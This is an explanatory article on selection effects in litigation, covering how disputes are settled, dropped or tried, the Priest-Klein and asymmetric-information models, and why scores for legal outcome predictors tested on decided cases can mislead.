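# Selection effects in litigated cases and the evaluation of outcome predictors

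## How disputes end and what an outcome predictor is tested on

Most legal disputes end without a court deciding them. The injured person lets the matter go, the two sides agree on a payment, or someone starts a lawsuit and later drops it. The cases that courts do decide can differ from the others in the strength of the claim, the money at stake or the kind of people involved. Researchers call this a selection effect, meaning a difference between the cases in a dataset and the wider population that is caused by how the cases came to be in the dataset. George Priest, a law professor, and Benjamin Klein, an economist, made the idea central to the economic study of courts in 1984 with *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, which argued that disputes reaching trial are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025)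 reviews the work since then and concludes that this part of the argument has held up.

Selection effects also matter to anyone who builds an outcome predictor, a model that predicts a case's result or the probability of each possible result. Scholars have used statistics to forecast court decisions since at least the 1960s, mostly those of the US Supreme Court, and with language models they can now work from the full text of ordinary court files. To test a predictor, builders need cases with known results, and decided cases are the easiest to find. But the people who want forecasts usually have an open dispute, which in the United States a court will probably never decide.

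### From injury to published opinion

Suppose a delivery van knocks down a cyclist in Manhattan and she breaks her wrist. She already has a dispute, because a dispute is any conflict that could go to court, whether or not anyone files a suit. She may do nothing about it because she blames herself or does not know she has a legal claim. Such disputes are probably the largest group to drop out, but they leave no legal record and nobody keeps a list of them.

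If she asks the van's owner for money, the dispute becomes a claim, and the owner's insurer may pay it and keep the file. She may also hire a lawyer, in the United States typically for a contingent fee, where the lawyer receives only a share of whatever she recovers. New York's courts are unusual in having required contingent-fee lawyers since 1957 to file a confidential "closing statement" on how each claim ended, even a claim that never reached a court. In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) analysed these statements for 292,689 claims from 2004 to 2013. Almost half of the claims ended before anyone filed a suit. About three-quarters of those ended in settlement, an agreement between the parties that ends a dispute without a court deciding it, and clients abandoned most of the others. "Almost half" may be slightly high, because the study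 counted a claim as unfiled when the lawyer had left the line for the court blank, and lawyers also left it blank in about a fifth of adjudicated cases. An ordinary court database would contain none of the claims that ended before a suit.

A lawsuit begins when the plaintiff, the person suing, files a statement of the dispute, which American lawyers call a complaint, with the court. The court then opens a docket, its running list of everything the parties and the judge file. The defendant is supposed to answer, but in American state courts, where most civil litigation takes place, many do not. The National Center for State Courts (2015) collected 925,344 civil cases that ended in 2012 and 2013 in ten urban counties. About 46% ended in a judgment, and the Center believed most of these were default judgments, which a court enters because the defendant did not respond. Most of the cases were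 unlike the cyclist's, since nearly two-thirds were contract disputes, many of them debt collections and landlord-tenant matters. Three-quarters of all judgments were for less than $5,200, and in 76% of cases at least one side had no lawyer. A default judgment is recorded as a win for the plaintiff although nobody contested the claim.

When the defendant does answer, the parties exchange evidence and file motions, which are requests for a ruling. Two kinds of motion can end a case. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that the complaint would give no legal ground for recovery even if everything in it were true. In a motion for summary judgment, a party argues that the judge can decide without a trial because the evidence leaves no real disagreement about the facts. A judge who grants either motion against the whole claim has adjudicated (decided) the case without a trial. If the judge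 denies the motion, the parties can still settle before the verdict or even after it.

Very few cases reach a verdict. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, the federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year ending September 2025. Only 0.4% of them (1,681) reached trial, down from 4.3% in 1990. About 15% of the 2025 cases ended without any court action, and another 78% ended after some court action but before the pretrial stage, when the judge and lawyers prepare for trial.

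After a judgment, the losing side can appeal by asking a higher court to correct errors, chiefly errors of law. Many losers do not, because an appeal costs money and the chance of success is modest. The last step is publication. Juries give verdicts without reasons, trial judges write opinions on only some of their rulings, and US federal appeals courts mark most of their decisions as unpublished, although legal databases often carry them anyway. A researcher who downloads published opinions therefore has only the cases that remain after the injured person, the insurer, their lawyers and the judges have each had a chance to end the dispute or leave it unpublished.

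### Why the settlement rate is not one minus the trial rate

A case can end without a trial or a settlement if the plaintiff gives up, a judge grants a motion, or the defendant never appears. Priest and Klein had evidence that about 1% of American disputes went to trial and, as Klerman and Lee explain, inferred that the other 99% settled, which does not follow.

In the 1960s, Laurence Ross examined closed insurance claims from car accidents and found that 4% went to trial. Later writers cited his study as proof that 95% or more of cases settle. Helland and colleagues went back to Ross's figures and found that another 32% of claimants had received nothing without going to trial, which means they had dropped their claims. The settlement rate was therefore 64%.

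The most careful estimate of the settlement rate for filed lawsuits comes from Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, which used about 3,300 cases from two federal districts, one in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia. The settlement rate was 57.7% in one district and 71.6% in the other, and dispositive motions, which can end a case, resolved about 13% of cases. These findings are the basis for the usual statement that about two-thirds of American cases settle.

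Even that figure is partly guesswork, because court clerks had marked only about 22% of the cases as settled. For most of the others, Eisenberg and Lanvers had to infer a settlement from the plaintiff's voluntary withdrawal of the suit, and a plaintiff may withdraw because the other side has paid or because the case is hopeless. They classed under 1% as abandoned, which Helland and colleagues consider unrealistically low, so the true settlement rate is probably lower than the published one. It is hard to tell how much lower, because plaintiffs abandoned 6% of filed claims in the New York data and 24% of filed suits in Ross's.

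The settlement rate depends on what counts as a settlement. In New York, 84% of all claims settled, clients abandoned 13%, and courts adjudicated 1.3%. If abandoned claims count as settlements because the parties ended them themselves, the rate rises above 98%. Some settlements are partial. A plaintiff who sues three companies may settle with one and fight the other two. In *Settlement as Construct*, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) found that parties often use agreements to drop some defendants or claims while the lawsuit goes on. They trained models on 11 million docket entries and found almost 40,000 resolutions by the parties that the main official source of federal data had missed.

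State court outcomes are even harder to interpret. In the ten-county data, clerks recorded 10% of cases as settled, but another third ended in dismissal, and the National Center for State Courts could say only that those cases had possibly settled.

Outside the United States the settlement rate is often 20% or lower, according to a 2022 survey of the largest economies by Yun-chien Chang and Daniel Klerman, which Klerman and Lee cite. At that rate, settlement removes far fewer filed cases from the set of judgments than it does in New York, although injured people who never file are missing everywhere. Most empirical tests of selection use American data, and Chang and Hubbard (2021) point out that the United States has unusually frequent settlement and costly litigation, so those findings may not carry over to other countries.

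### What goes in, what comes out, and who is asking

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of an outcome predictor, because the system was meant to forecast from a litigant's position. The researchers assembled 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. For each document in a case, the model makes a new forecast from the record as it stood on that day. The researchers reduce the record to 98 features, including the type of court, the area of law, the kinds of parties, the text of the filings, the results of the most similar earlier cases, and the past record of the judge and the law firms. The model estimates the probabilities that the plaintiff wins, that the plaintiff loses, and that the parties settle. For the cyclist, a month after filing, these might be 20%, 25% and 55%. The researchers remove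 the document that records the ending and everything filed on or after its date, so that the input doesn't reveal the outcome.

Many other predictors have an easier task. Lera and colleagues note that much earlier work gave the model text that became available only with the decision, such as the court's own statement of the facts, and that most of it had the model predict either a win or a loss, with no option for settlement.

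People need outcome forecasts at different stages of a dispute. A plaintiff wants one when deciding whether to file a lawsuit. A litigation funder, an investor who pays a plaintiff's costs in return for part of the proceeds, wants one when pricing the claim. An insurer needs one to set a reserve, the money it holds back to pay a claim, and may have to do so within weeks of the accident. A defendant needs one when a settlement offer arrives, and a lawyer needs one when advising on a motion for summary judgment. Researchers use forecasts to measure how uncertain the law is or to test theories about which disputes settle.

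The target population is all the cases a predictor is meant for, and it depends on when in a dispute the predictor is used. For an insurer assessing new claims, it includes claims that people will drop, claims that the insurer will pay at once and the few that will reach a jury. A lawyer advising on summary judgment deals only with cases that have already lasted months or years, and these are much more like published cases.

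### Four ways to score a forecast

In an example with four decided cases, the plaintiffs won the first two and lost the last two, and a predictor had put their chances of winning at 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted outcome matches the real one. If any chance above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the plaintiff wins, the predictor is right about the first and last cases, so its accuracy is 50%. That number means little without the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a given set of cases. A base-rate guess is always the most common outcome. In a set where plaintiffs lose 90 cases in 100, it is right 90% of the time without using any information about the individual cases. In the four cases here, it is also right 50% of the time, so the predictor is no more accurate than the base-rate guess.

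AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a plaintiff win, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Two wins and two losses make four win-loss pairs. The predictor scores the win higher in three of them, and in the fourth it gives the loss 0.6 and the win 0.4, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

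The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of cases, p is the stated chance that the plaintiff wins, and o is 1 if the plaintiff won and 0 otherwise. The four squared errors are 0.04, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04, so the Brier score is their mean, 0.20. Lower scores are better. A predictor that states the base rate b for every case scores b × (1 − b), which is 0.25 in this set but 0.09 in a set where plaintiffs win one case in ten. A low Brier score, like high accuracy, can therefore come from a lopsided set of cases.

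A predictor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Plaintiffs should win about 30% of the cases in which it gives them a 30% chance. A predictor that gave 0.9 to every eventual winner and 0.8 to every eventual loser would order the cases perfectly, and so have a perfect AUC, but its calibration would be terrible. It would still be useful to an insurer that only wants to know which files to look at first, but a funder who multiplies the probability by the value of the claim would lose a great deal of money. Lawyers' own forecasts are often poorly calibrated, according to research that Lera and colleagues cite, which is one reason to want a model.

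All four measures compare forecasts with known results in a set of cases, so they can change when the set does. In the sample of Lera and colleagues, 44% of cases ended in a loss for the plaintiff, 22% in a win and 34% in a settlement, so always predicting a loss would be right 44% of the time. Most studies exclude settlements, which here would raise that figure to 67% without any improvement in the predictions.

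There is also no simple way to add the settled cases back. Suppose the cyclist accepts $12,000, the median settlement in the New York data, and a predictor had given her a 70% chance of winning at trial. Because no trial took place, no one can mark that forecast right or wrong. What can we learn about a case like hers from a score on a test set that holds only decided cases?

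## Why close cases go to trial: the Priest-Klein model

We can apply a score on decided cases to the cyclist's claim only if we know which disputes reach a decision. Priest and Klein explained this selection through the parties' own forecasts. Two sides who expect roughly the same result from a trial have good reason to settle and save the cost, but they go to court when their forecasts differ by enough. Economists call this theory divergent expectations. Priest and Klein argued that forecasts differ most when the facts put a case close to the line between winning and losing.

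The idea that trials come from disagreement was about a decade old when Priest and Klein wrote. In the early 1970s, William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould had worked out when two parties with given forecasts of a trial's outcome would fail to settle. Priest and Klein added an account of where those forecasts come from.

### Facts on a line

The model places every dispute at a point y on a line, according to the defendant's degree of fault. The decision standard, y∗, is the point that separates the cases the plaintiff should win from those the defendant should win. Courts in the model make no mistakes, so the plaintiff wins every case above y∗ and loses the rest.

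In *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018) illustrate this with a speeding driver, an example that fits the cyclist's case. Let y be the van's speed, and suppose the driver is liable for anything above a limit of 30 mph, though real negligence law looks at more than speed. The cyclist wins if the van was doing 31 mph and loses if it was doing 29.

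Both sides know the limit, but neither knows the true speed. The cyclist remembers what she saw, the driver remembers glancing at the speedometer, and there may be a witness or a skid mark. Each side's estimate is the true speed plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 5 mph, an estimate falls within 5 mph of the true speed about two times in three.

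A party who knows that an estimate may be off can turn it into a probability. Picture a bell curve centred on the estimate. The share of the curve that lies above 30 mph is the chance that the van was speeding:

Pp = Φ((yp − y∗)/σ) and Pd = Φ((yd − y∗)/σ)

Here yp and yd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Pp and Pd are both forecasts of the probability that the plaintiff wins. If σ is 5 mph, an estimate of 30 mph gives a 50% chance of a plaintiff win, 25 mph gives 16%, and 20 mph gives about 2%.

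Most later models leave out the facts and have the parties estimate the true probability of winning directly. Klerman and Lee suggest a technical reason why Priest and Klein instead had the parties estimate where a case falls on a line of facts. If a claim has a 99% chance of winning and a party's error is typically ten points either way, the party will sometimes estimate a chance above 100%. A line of facts has no ends, so the same size of error can apply everywhere on it.

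### When a settlement is possible

Suppose the cyclist would be awarded $100,000 for winning at trial. A trial costs each side $15,000, and a settlement costs each side $5,000 in lawyers' time.

If she goes to trial, she expects Pp × $100,000, less $15,000. If she settles for some amount x, she keeps x less $5,000. She therefore does better by settling whenever x is more than Pp × $100,000 − $10,000. The van's owner expects a trial to cost Pd × $100,000 plus $15,000, and a settlement to cost x plus $5,000, so the owner will pay anything up to Pd × $100,000 + $10,000. If her minimum is higher than the owner's maximum, no settlement can satisfy both, and the case goes to trial. In symbols, that happens when

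Pp × J − Cp + Sp > Pd × J + Cd − Sd

where J is the award, Cp and Cd are the two sides' trial costs, and Sp and Sd are their settlement costs. If C is the total cost of trial and S the total cost of settling, this becomes the Landes-Posner-Gould condition:

Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

With the cyclist's numbers, the right-hand side is ($30,000 − $10,000)/$100,000, or 0.20. The case goes to trial only if her forecast of her chances of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the owner's. The condition assumes that both sides care only about the average amount of money they will gain or lose, not about risk.

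Suppose the plaintiff estimates the van's speed at 30 mph and the owner estimates it at 25. Her forecast is 50% and the owner's is 16%, a difference of 34 points. She wants at least $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000, and the owner will pay at most $16,000 + $10,000 = $26,000. Her minimum is $14,000 more than the owner's maximum, so the case goes to trial.

Suppose instead that both estimates are 15 mph higher, so she thinks the van was doing 45 and the owner thinks 40. They still disagree by 5 mph, but her estimate is now three standard deviations above the limit and the owner's is two, so she puts her chance of winning at 99.9% and the owner puts it at 97.7%. She will take anything above $89,900 and the owner will pay anything up to $107,700, so they can settle at any sum in between. The owner would pay a little more than the award because losing at trial means paying lawyers' fees too.

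The direction of a disagreement also matters. If she thinks the van was doing 25 mph and the owner thinks 30, both sides are pessimistic, so she would accept as little as $6,000 and the owner would pay up to $60,000. If both put the speed at exactly 30, the case is as close as possible, but they can still settle for anything between $40,000 and $60,000. A close case goes to trial only if the two sides also misjudge it in their own favour, and near the standard a small misjudgement is enough.

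### Why tried cases crowd around the standard

Because the errors are random, each dispute has a probability of going to trial. If the van was doing exactly 30 mph, each side's forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that the plaintiff's exceeds the defendant's by more than 0.20 is 0.8²/2, or 32%. Away from the limit, the chance of trial has to be computed numerically. It is about 24% if the van was doing 35 mph, 9% at 40 and 1% at 45. The figures are the same for 25, 20 and 15 mph, respectively. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, prove this symmetry, which follows from the symmetry of the bell curve.

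The chance of trial depends on how far the van's speed was from the limit, measured in units of σ. Suppose both sides get partial data from the van's satellite tracker, and σ falls from 5 mph to 2.5. A van doing 35 mph is now two standard deviations over the limit instead of one, and its chance of trial drops from 24% to 9%. As σ shrinks further, only disputes in a narrow band around 30 mph have any real chance of trial. A band that narrow contains about as many vans just over the limit as just under it, even if almost all the vans outside it were driving slowly. Courts therefore decide about as many cases for plaintiffs as for defendants.

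Suppose the speeds of the vans in all such disputes follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 mph and a standard deviation of 5. Only 16% of the vans were over the limit, so plaintiffs would win 16% of cases if every dispute went to trial. With the costs above, the model gives these results:

| Typical error of each side (σ) | Share of disputes that go to trial | Plaintiff win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
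| 5 mph | 21% | 21% |
| 2.5 mph | 12% | 30% |
| 1 mph | 5% | 41% |
| 0.25 mph | 1% | 48% |

The law and the vans are the same in every row, and only the parties' accuracy changes. Lowering the limit to 20 mph would make 84% of the vans liable, but the win rate at trial would still approach 50% as σ shrank, this time from above. Priest and Klein wrote, "In the limit, the proportion of victories will approach 50 percent exactly."

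### Six claims and their conditions

Priest and Klein (1984) supported their argument with graphs and simulations rather than proofs. Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, put the model into equations. Lee and Klerman (2016) gave the first proofs and separated six claims that readers of the 1984 article had often confused with one another.

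The trial selection hypothesis is that disputes that reach trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. Lee and Klerman proved it for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and nowhere zero, meaning it has no sudden jumps, infinitely tall spikes or stretches of the line without disputes. The hypothesis also holds under most other models of litigation, including those where one side knows more than the other. The only exception Klerman and Lee know of is Helland, Klerman and Lee's *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), which found that settlements and court awards in New York were very similar and presents a model without selection to fit them.

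Most people who cite Priest and Klein are referring to the fifty-percent limit hypothesis, that the win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors approach zero. Lee and Klerman proved it on the same conditions, provided the plaintiff stands to gain exactly what the defendant stands to lose. In the original model, the parties make their forecasts as if every speed had been equally likely beforehand. But if the cyclist knew that most vans in such disputes were doing about 25 mph, she should lower her forecast. Lee and Klerman also showed that the win rate still approaches 50% when the parties make this correction, because such general knowledge matters less as the direct evidence improves.

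Under the irrelevance of dispute distribution hypothesis, the win rate in the limit does not depend on how disputes are spread along the line. The proof needs the distribution to be continuous at the standard. If many drivers deliberately keep just under 30 mph, there might be twice as many disputes immediately below the speed limit as immediately above it. Then, however narrow the band around the speed limit becomes, two-thirds of the vans in it are under the speed limit, and plaintiffs win a third of trials. The model also depends on facts varying smoothly. In a simplified version where facts come in separate steps, Schweizer, in *Litigated Cases*, found that plaintiffs win 50% of trials only if every level of fault is equally common.

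One side often has more at stake than the other, and the asymmetric stakes hypothesis covers those disputes. Suppose a patient sues a surgeon for $50,000, and a verdict against the surgeon would also cost $50,000 in lost patients. With the same legal costs as before, the case goes to trial only if half the patient's forecast exceeds the surgeon's by more than 0.20. Since the patient's forecast cannot be above 100%, the surgeon's must be below 30%. The surgeon therefore goes to trial only when fairly confident of winning, and most of the cases tried fall below the standard. Lee and Klerman proved that in the limit the side with more at stake wins more than half of trials, and that plaintiffs win all of them if their stake is large enough. For example, a patent owner who would gain $130,000 from a judgment that costs the defendant $100,000 will refuse to settle even when both sides are certain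 the owner will win, and in the limit these sure wins make up virtually all trials.

Under the fifty-percent bias hypothesis, which covers errors of ordinary size, the win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute were tried. Every row of the table fits it. Lee and Klerman proved it for small errors when the stakes are equal, and for errors of any size when disputes follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution from a class that includes the bell curve. It can fail for other distributions. For example, if 60% of the vans were doing 60 mph and the rest 29 mph, trying every case would give plaintiffs a 60% win rate. But with σ at 5 mph, nearly all the cases against the faster vans settle, so the trials come from the vans at 29 mph, and plaintiffs lose almost every one.

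The last of the six, the no inferences hypothesis, is that the win rate at trial provides no information about the law or the judges because selection always returns it to the same value. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that this is generally false because selection is only partial. In the table's example, if the limit fell from 30 to 25 mph and nobody changed how they drove, the share of vans over the limit would rise from 16% to 50%. With an error of 2.5 mph, the win rate at trial would rise from 30% to 50%, so selection would shrink the change without hiding it. With an error of 0.25 mph, the win rate would rise only from 48% to 50%, and a researcher would probably miss the change.

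Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, considers the 2014 argument too optimistic. A rise in the win rate reliably indicates a more generous law only under certain conditions, and Gelbach argues that researchers can hardly tell from the data whether those conditions hold. Assuming that they hold is then not very different from assuming that selection causes no trouble. Gelbach also showed that the 50% result depends heavily on how Priest and Klein generate forecasts. If the Landes-Posner-Gould condition stays in place but the forecasts can follow other patterns, any win rate is possible, even as both sides' forecasts approach perfect accuracy.

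### Objections

Nobody can observe the limit. If the parties made no errors, they would always agree, no case would go to trial, and there would be no win rate to measure. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) therefore called most earlier tests of the model unsatisfactory, because those tests had looked for a 50% win rate in ordinary data. The limit can still be a useful guide if the real world is near it, and Priest and Klein thought it was, since they believed that 99% of disputes settled. The bottom row of the table shows a world with a settlement rate like that. Real settlement rates are much lower, so the parties must be making much larger errors than Priest and Klein supposed, and win rates need not be anywhere near 50%.

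Priest and Klein also misjudged the cost term, (C − S)/J. They set it at one third because American plaintiffs' lawyers usually take a third of what the client recovers. But as Klerman and Lee point out, a client with a simple one-third fee pays that share whether the case settles or goes to trial, so the fee adds nothing to C − S on the plaintiff's side. The one-third figure also leaves out the defendant's costs. The mistake matters because researchers cannot see the errors in the parties' forecasts and have to infer them from the trial rate. When trials are expensive, even parties who disagree a good deal will settle, so a low trial rate does not prove that they forecast well. Klerman and Lee conclude that the cost mistake is one reason Priest and Klein thought the errors were so small.

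Economists who study bargaining object to a more basic assumption in Priest and Klein's model, that every case settles unless it meets the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, under which no settlement could satisfy both sides. They call this assumption efficient bargaining. But when the cyclist wants at least $89,900 and the owner would pay up to $107,700, each may hold out for most of the $17,800 difference and end up in a trial that neither wanted. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in many situations where each side has private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both sides, unless an outsider subsidizes it.

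Lee and Klerman reply that the theorem assumes the two sides' private valuations are unrelated. In the Priest-Klein model, both valuations depend on the true speed of the van, so they are correlated. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showed in 1992 that an efficient procedure can exist for correlated valuations, though it may need a third party who breaks even on average. This makes the model's assumption consistent but hardly realistic, since few litigants use such a procedure.

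A related objection is that the two sides would learn from each other's offers. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. If that applied to litigants, they would never go to trial. Lee and Klerman answer that Aumann's result requires both sides to reveal what they really think, and a litigant who wants a good settlement has a strong reason not to. They add that the parties may not start from the same beliefs.

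Priest and Klein also assumed that the threat to sue always works, even when the plaintiff expects to lose money at trial. If the cyclist's estimate is 20 mph and the owner's is 15, their forecasts are 2.3% and 0.1%, and the owner will pay up to $10,100 to avoid a trial. But she expects to lose $12,700 at trial after costs, so the owner might refuse to pay, expecting her to drop the claim. Lee and Klerman consider what happens if such claims never become lawsuits, and find that the win rate at trial does not change. A case reaches trial only if the plaintiff's forecast is more than 20 points above the defendant's, so the plaintiff's forecast must be above 20%. Her expected award is then over $20,000, which is more than the $15,000 that a trial costs her. The claims that a plaintiff expects to lose money on at trial would all have settled anyway. The argument still has a gap, because a plaintiff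 who knew that such claims always settle might file one.

### Adding a bargaining procedure

Klerman, Lee and Liu rebuilt the model in 2018 so that it no longer depended on efficient bargaining. They kept the line of facts and both parties' imperfect estimates, and added explicit rules for settlement offers. They also allowed courts to err in favor of either side.

In one version, the plaintiff makes a single demand and the defendant must accept it or go to trial. A plaintiff with weak evidence can safely demand $10,000. Any defendant with the van owner's costs will pay it, because a trial would cost them $10,000 more than settling, before any payment to the plaintiff, even if they were certain to win. All plaintiffs whose estimates fall below some point ask for that sum and get it. Above that point, the demand rises with the estimate. The defendant can infer from a high demand that the plaintiff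 has good evidence, but may still refuse if their own estimate is favourable.

Under these rules, extreme cases still settle and close ones still go to trial, but plaintiffs and defendants no longer win equal shares of trials. Many of the weaker claims settle for small amounts, and the claims most likely to reach trial lie slightly on the plaintiff's side of the standard. In one set of calculations, plaintiffs won 68% of trials when courts made no errors and each side's trial costs were a third of the award. When weak claims won a third of the time and strong ones two-thirds, plaintiffs won 55% to 59% of trials, and the highest possible rate was 67%.

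Better information does not remove the imbalance, because as σ shrinks, the trials move closer to the standard but the same proportion of them stay on the plaintiff's side. Klerman and colleagues proved this for parties who ignore the general distribution of disputes, and simulations gave the same result for parties who take it into account. If the defendant makes the offer, defendants win most trials instead. The 50% result returns if each side is equally likely to make the offer, their trial costs are equal, and courts err equally often in both directions.

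They also tried a sealed-bid procedure called the Chatterjee-Samuelson mechanism. The plaintiff sends a neutral person a secret demand, and the defendant sends a secret offer. If the demand is no higher than the offer, the case settles at the midpoint, and otherwise it goes to trial. When the two sides are equally aggressive at equal levels of confidence, close cases tend to go to trial and plaintiffs may win half of them. But the procedure has other equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. In one, the plaintiff demands the same high sum whatever the evidence, and defendants pay it unless they expect to win. The trials then include the most hopeless claims, and plaintiffs win only as often as weak claims do.

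In their 2025 review, Klerman and Lee cite this work as showing that the fifty-percent limit hypothesis survives under "some reasonable assumptions". The 2018 article is more guarded and calls the 50% prediction sensitive to the details of bargaining. It states with more confidence that close cases go to trial, although the stubborn plaintiff is an exception. It also cautions against reading too much into a lopsided win rate. If plaintiffs win 68% of trials, the evidence may still have been nearly balanced, with most cases only slightly on the plaintiff's side of the line.

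## When one side knows more: why any win rate is possible

Priest and Klein assumed that both sides have equally good evidence. In many disputes, though, one side knows more about the strength of the case, which economists call asymmetric information. The van's driver may know that he was reading a message when he hit the cyclist, while she does not. A trial can then happen even if neither side is too optimistic. The less informed side has to propose a settlement figure without knowing how strong the case is, and a figure that one opponent would accept may lead another to go to trial.

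Ivan P'ng published a model of this kind in 1983, and Bebchuk's *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (1984) developed the version that later writers treat as basic. Economists call these screening models because the uninformed side's offer separates opponents who accept it from those who refuse.

### One offer, two kinds of case

Suppose the award is $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and settling costs nothing. The plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning in the strong half of the cases and a 20% chance in the weak half. If every case went to trial, plaintiffs would win 50% of them.

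The defendant knows whether the case is strong or weak, and the plaintiff knows only that the two are equally likely. She makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and a refusal means a trial. A defendant in a strong case expects a trial to cost $80,000 in damages and $10,000 in fees, and so will pay up to $90,000. A defendant in a weak case will pay up to $30,000. If the plaintiff demands $30,000, every defendant pays. If she demands $90,000, only defendants in strong cases pay, and she takes the weak cases to trial, where she collects $20,000 on average and spends $10,000. The higher demand brings her an average of $50,000 across all cases, so she chooses it. Only weak cases reach trial, and plaintiffs win 20% of them.

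Suppose that only the plaintiff knows the type and the defendant makes the offer. A plaintiff with a weak case will accept $10,000, which is what she would net on average at trial, and one with a strong case will accept no less than $70,000. An offer of $70,000 would settle every case. An offer of $10,000 would settle only the weak cases and send the strong ones to trial, where they cost the defendant $90,000 each on average, for an average cost of $50,000 across all cases. The defendant therefore offers $10,000, and plaintiffs win 80% of the trials. The law, the accidents and the courts are the same in both versions.

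The plaintiff gains $60,000 in each strong case by asking for $90,000 instead of $30,000, but loses $20,000, the two sides' combined trial costs, in each weak one. If weak cases make up more than three-quarters of the total, she does better to ask for $30,000, and no case goes to trial.

In Bebchuk's model, a defendant can have any chance of losing, so each demand creates a cutoff. Defendants whose chance of losing is above the cutoff pay, and the rest go to trial. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the plaintiff's best demand is again $90,000 and the cutoff is 80%. Four-fifths of the cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win 40% of them. A defendant who is certain to lose pays $90,000 instead of the $110,000 that a trial would cost. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum 2014) explains that savings like this give defendants a reason to hide what they know.

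If a trial costs each side $20,000, the cutoff falls to 60%, fewer cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win only 30% of those that do. Waldfogel, in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, concluded that, in general, as trials become rarer, asymmetric information pushes the win rate towards 0 or 100%, whereas divergent expectations push it towards 50%. This difference can be used to test the theories against each other, but it depends on some cases being nearly hopeless for the uninformed side. If there are only two kinds of case, the win rate stays at 20% even when weak cases, and therefore trials, are very rare.

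The plaintiff's threat to go to trial must also be believable. If a trial cost each side $40,000, the same calculation would give a cutoff of 20% and a win rate of 10%, but she would be spending $40,000 to win $10,000 on average. In 1987, Barry Nalebuff was the first to model plaintiffs who can drop such cases, and he found that this option makes them demand more to settle. More defendants with poor cases then refuse, which raises the plaintiff's chance of winning the refused cases enough to make them worth taking to trial.

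### When the informed side makes the offer

In a signaling model, the side with private information makes the offer, and the other side tries to infer that information from it. Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs*, studied a plaintiff who knows how large her losses are and a defendant who has to estimate them from her demand. Klerman and Lee later adapted the model so that the plaintiff's private information is her chance of winning instead of the size of her losses.

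In the same two kinds of case, an informed plaintiff making an honest demand would ask for $90,000 if the case is strong and $30,000 if it is weak. If defendants paid every $90,000 demand, every plaintiff with a weak case would ask for that much too, so defendants have to refuse some of them. If they refuse three in four, a plaintiff who bluffs with a weak case gets $90,000 a quarter of the time and $10,000 otherwise. That averages $30,000, the same as the honest demand, so nobody gains by bluffing and the demand shows whether the case is strong. Defendants must keep refusing, or plaintiffs with weak cases would start bluffing. Three-quarters of the strong cases therefore go to trial, and plaintiffs win 80% of them. A plaintiff with a strong case averages $75,000, but could have had $90,000 if she had been able to prove its strength beforehand.

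Under both screening and signaling, therefore, the cases that favour the informed side are the most likely to reach trial. According to Klerman and colleagues, screening produces a sharp cutoff between settled and tried cases, whereas under signaling the chance of trial rises steadily with the strength of the informed side's case.

### Hylton's prediction and Shavell's proof

Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used this to predict how win rates differ across areas of law. Plaintiffs should win less than half of trials where defendants know more, more than half where plaintiffs know more, and about half where neither side knows more. Which side knows more depends on what the court must decide. In a negligence case, the court must decide how careful the defendant was, which the defendant usually knows best.

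*An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton 2000) adds the defendant's choice of how careful to be, and courts that make mistakes. Only the defendant knows whether he took proper care. The two kinds of case above fit this model if courts err one time in five, so that plaintiffs win 80% of cases against careless drivers and 20% of cases against careful ones. Careless drivers then offer $70,000, which plaintiffs accept. Careful drivers offer $10,000, which plaintiffs refuse three times in four. Only careful drivers go to trial, so every plaintiff victory is a court error. Someone who read only the judgments would conclude that the courts never catch a careless driver, even though careless drivers are paying $70,000 each in settlements. Hylton points out that a high rate of wrong verdicts can accompany a liability system that deters carelessness well.

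The model also has the odd consequence that the plaintiff win rate may fall if courts begin to find more careful defendants liable. Careless defendants may respond by settling more often, so a larger share of the defendants who go to trial are careful.

Hylton's prediction fits the low win rates in malpractice, product liability, employment discrimination and antitrust cases, but unequal stakes can produce the same pattern. As Klerman and Lee observe, a doctor probably knows more than the patient about what went wrong and also has a reputation to lose, so we can't tell from a low win rate which explanation is right.

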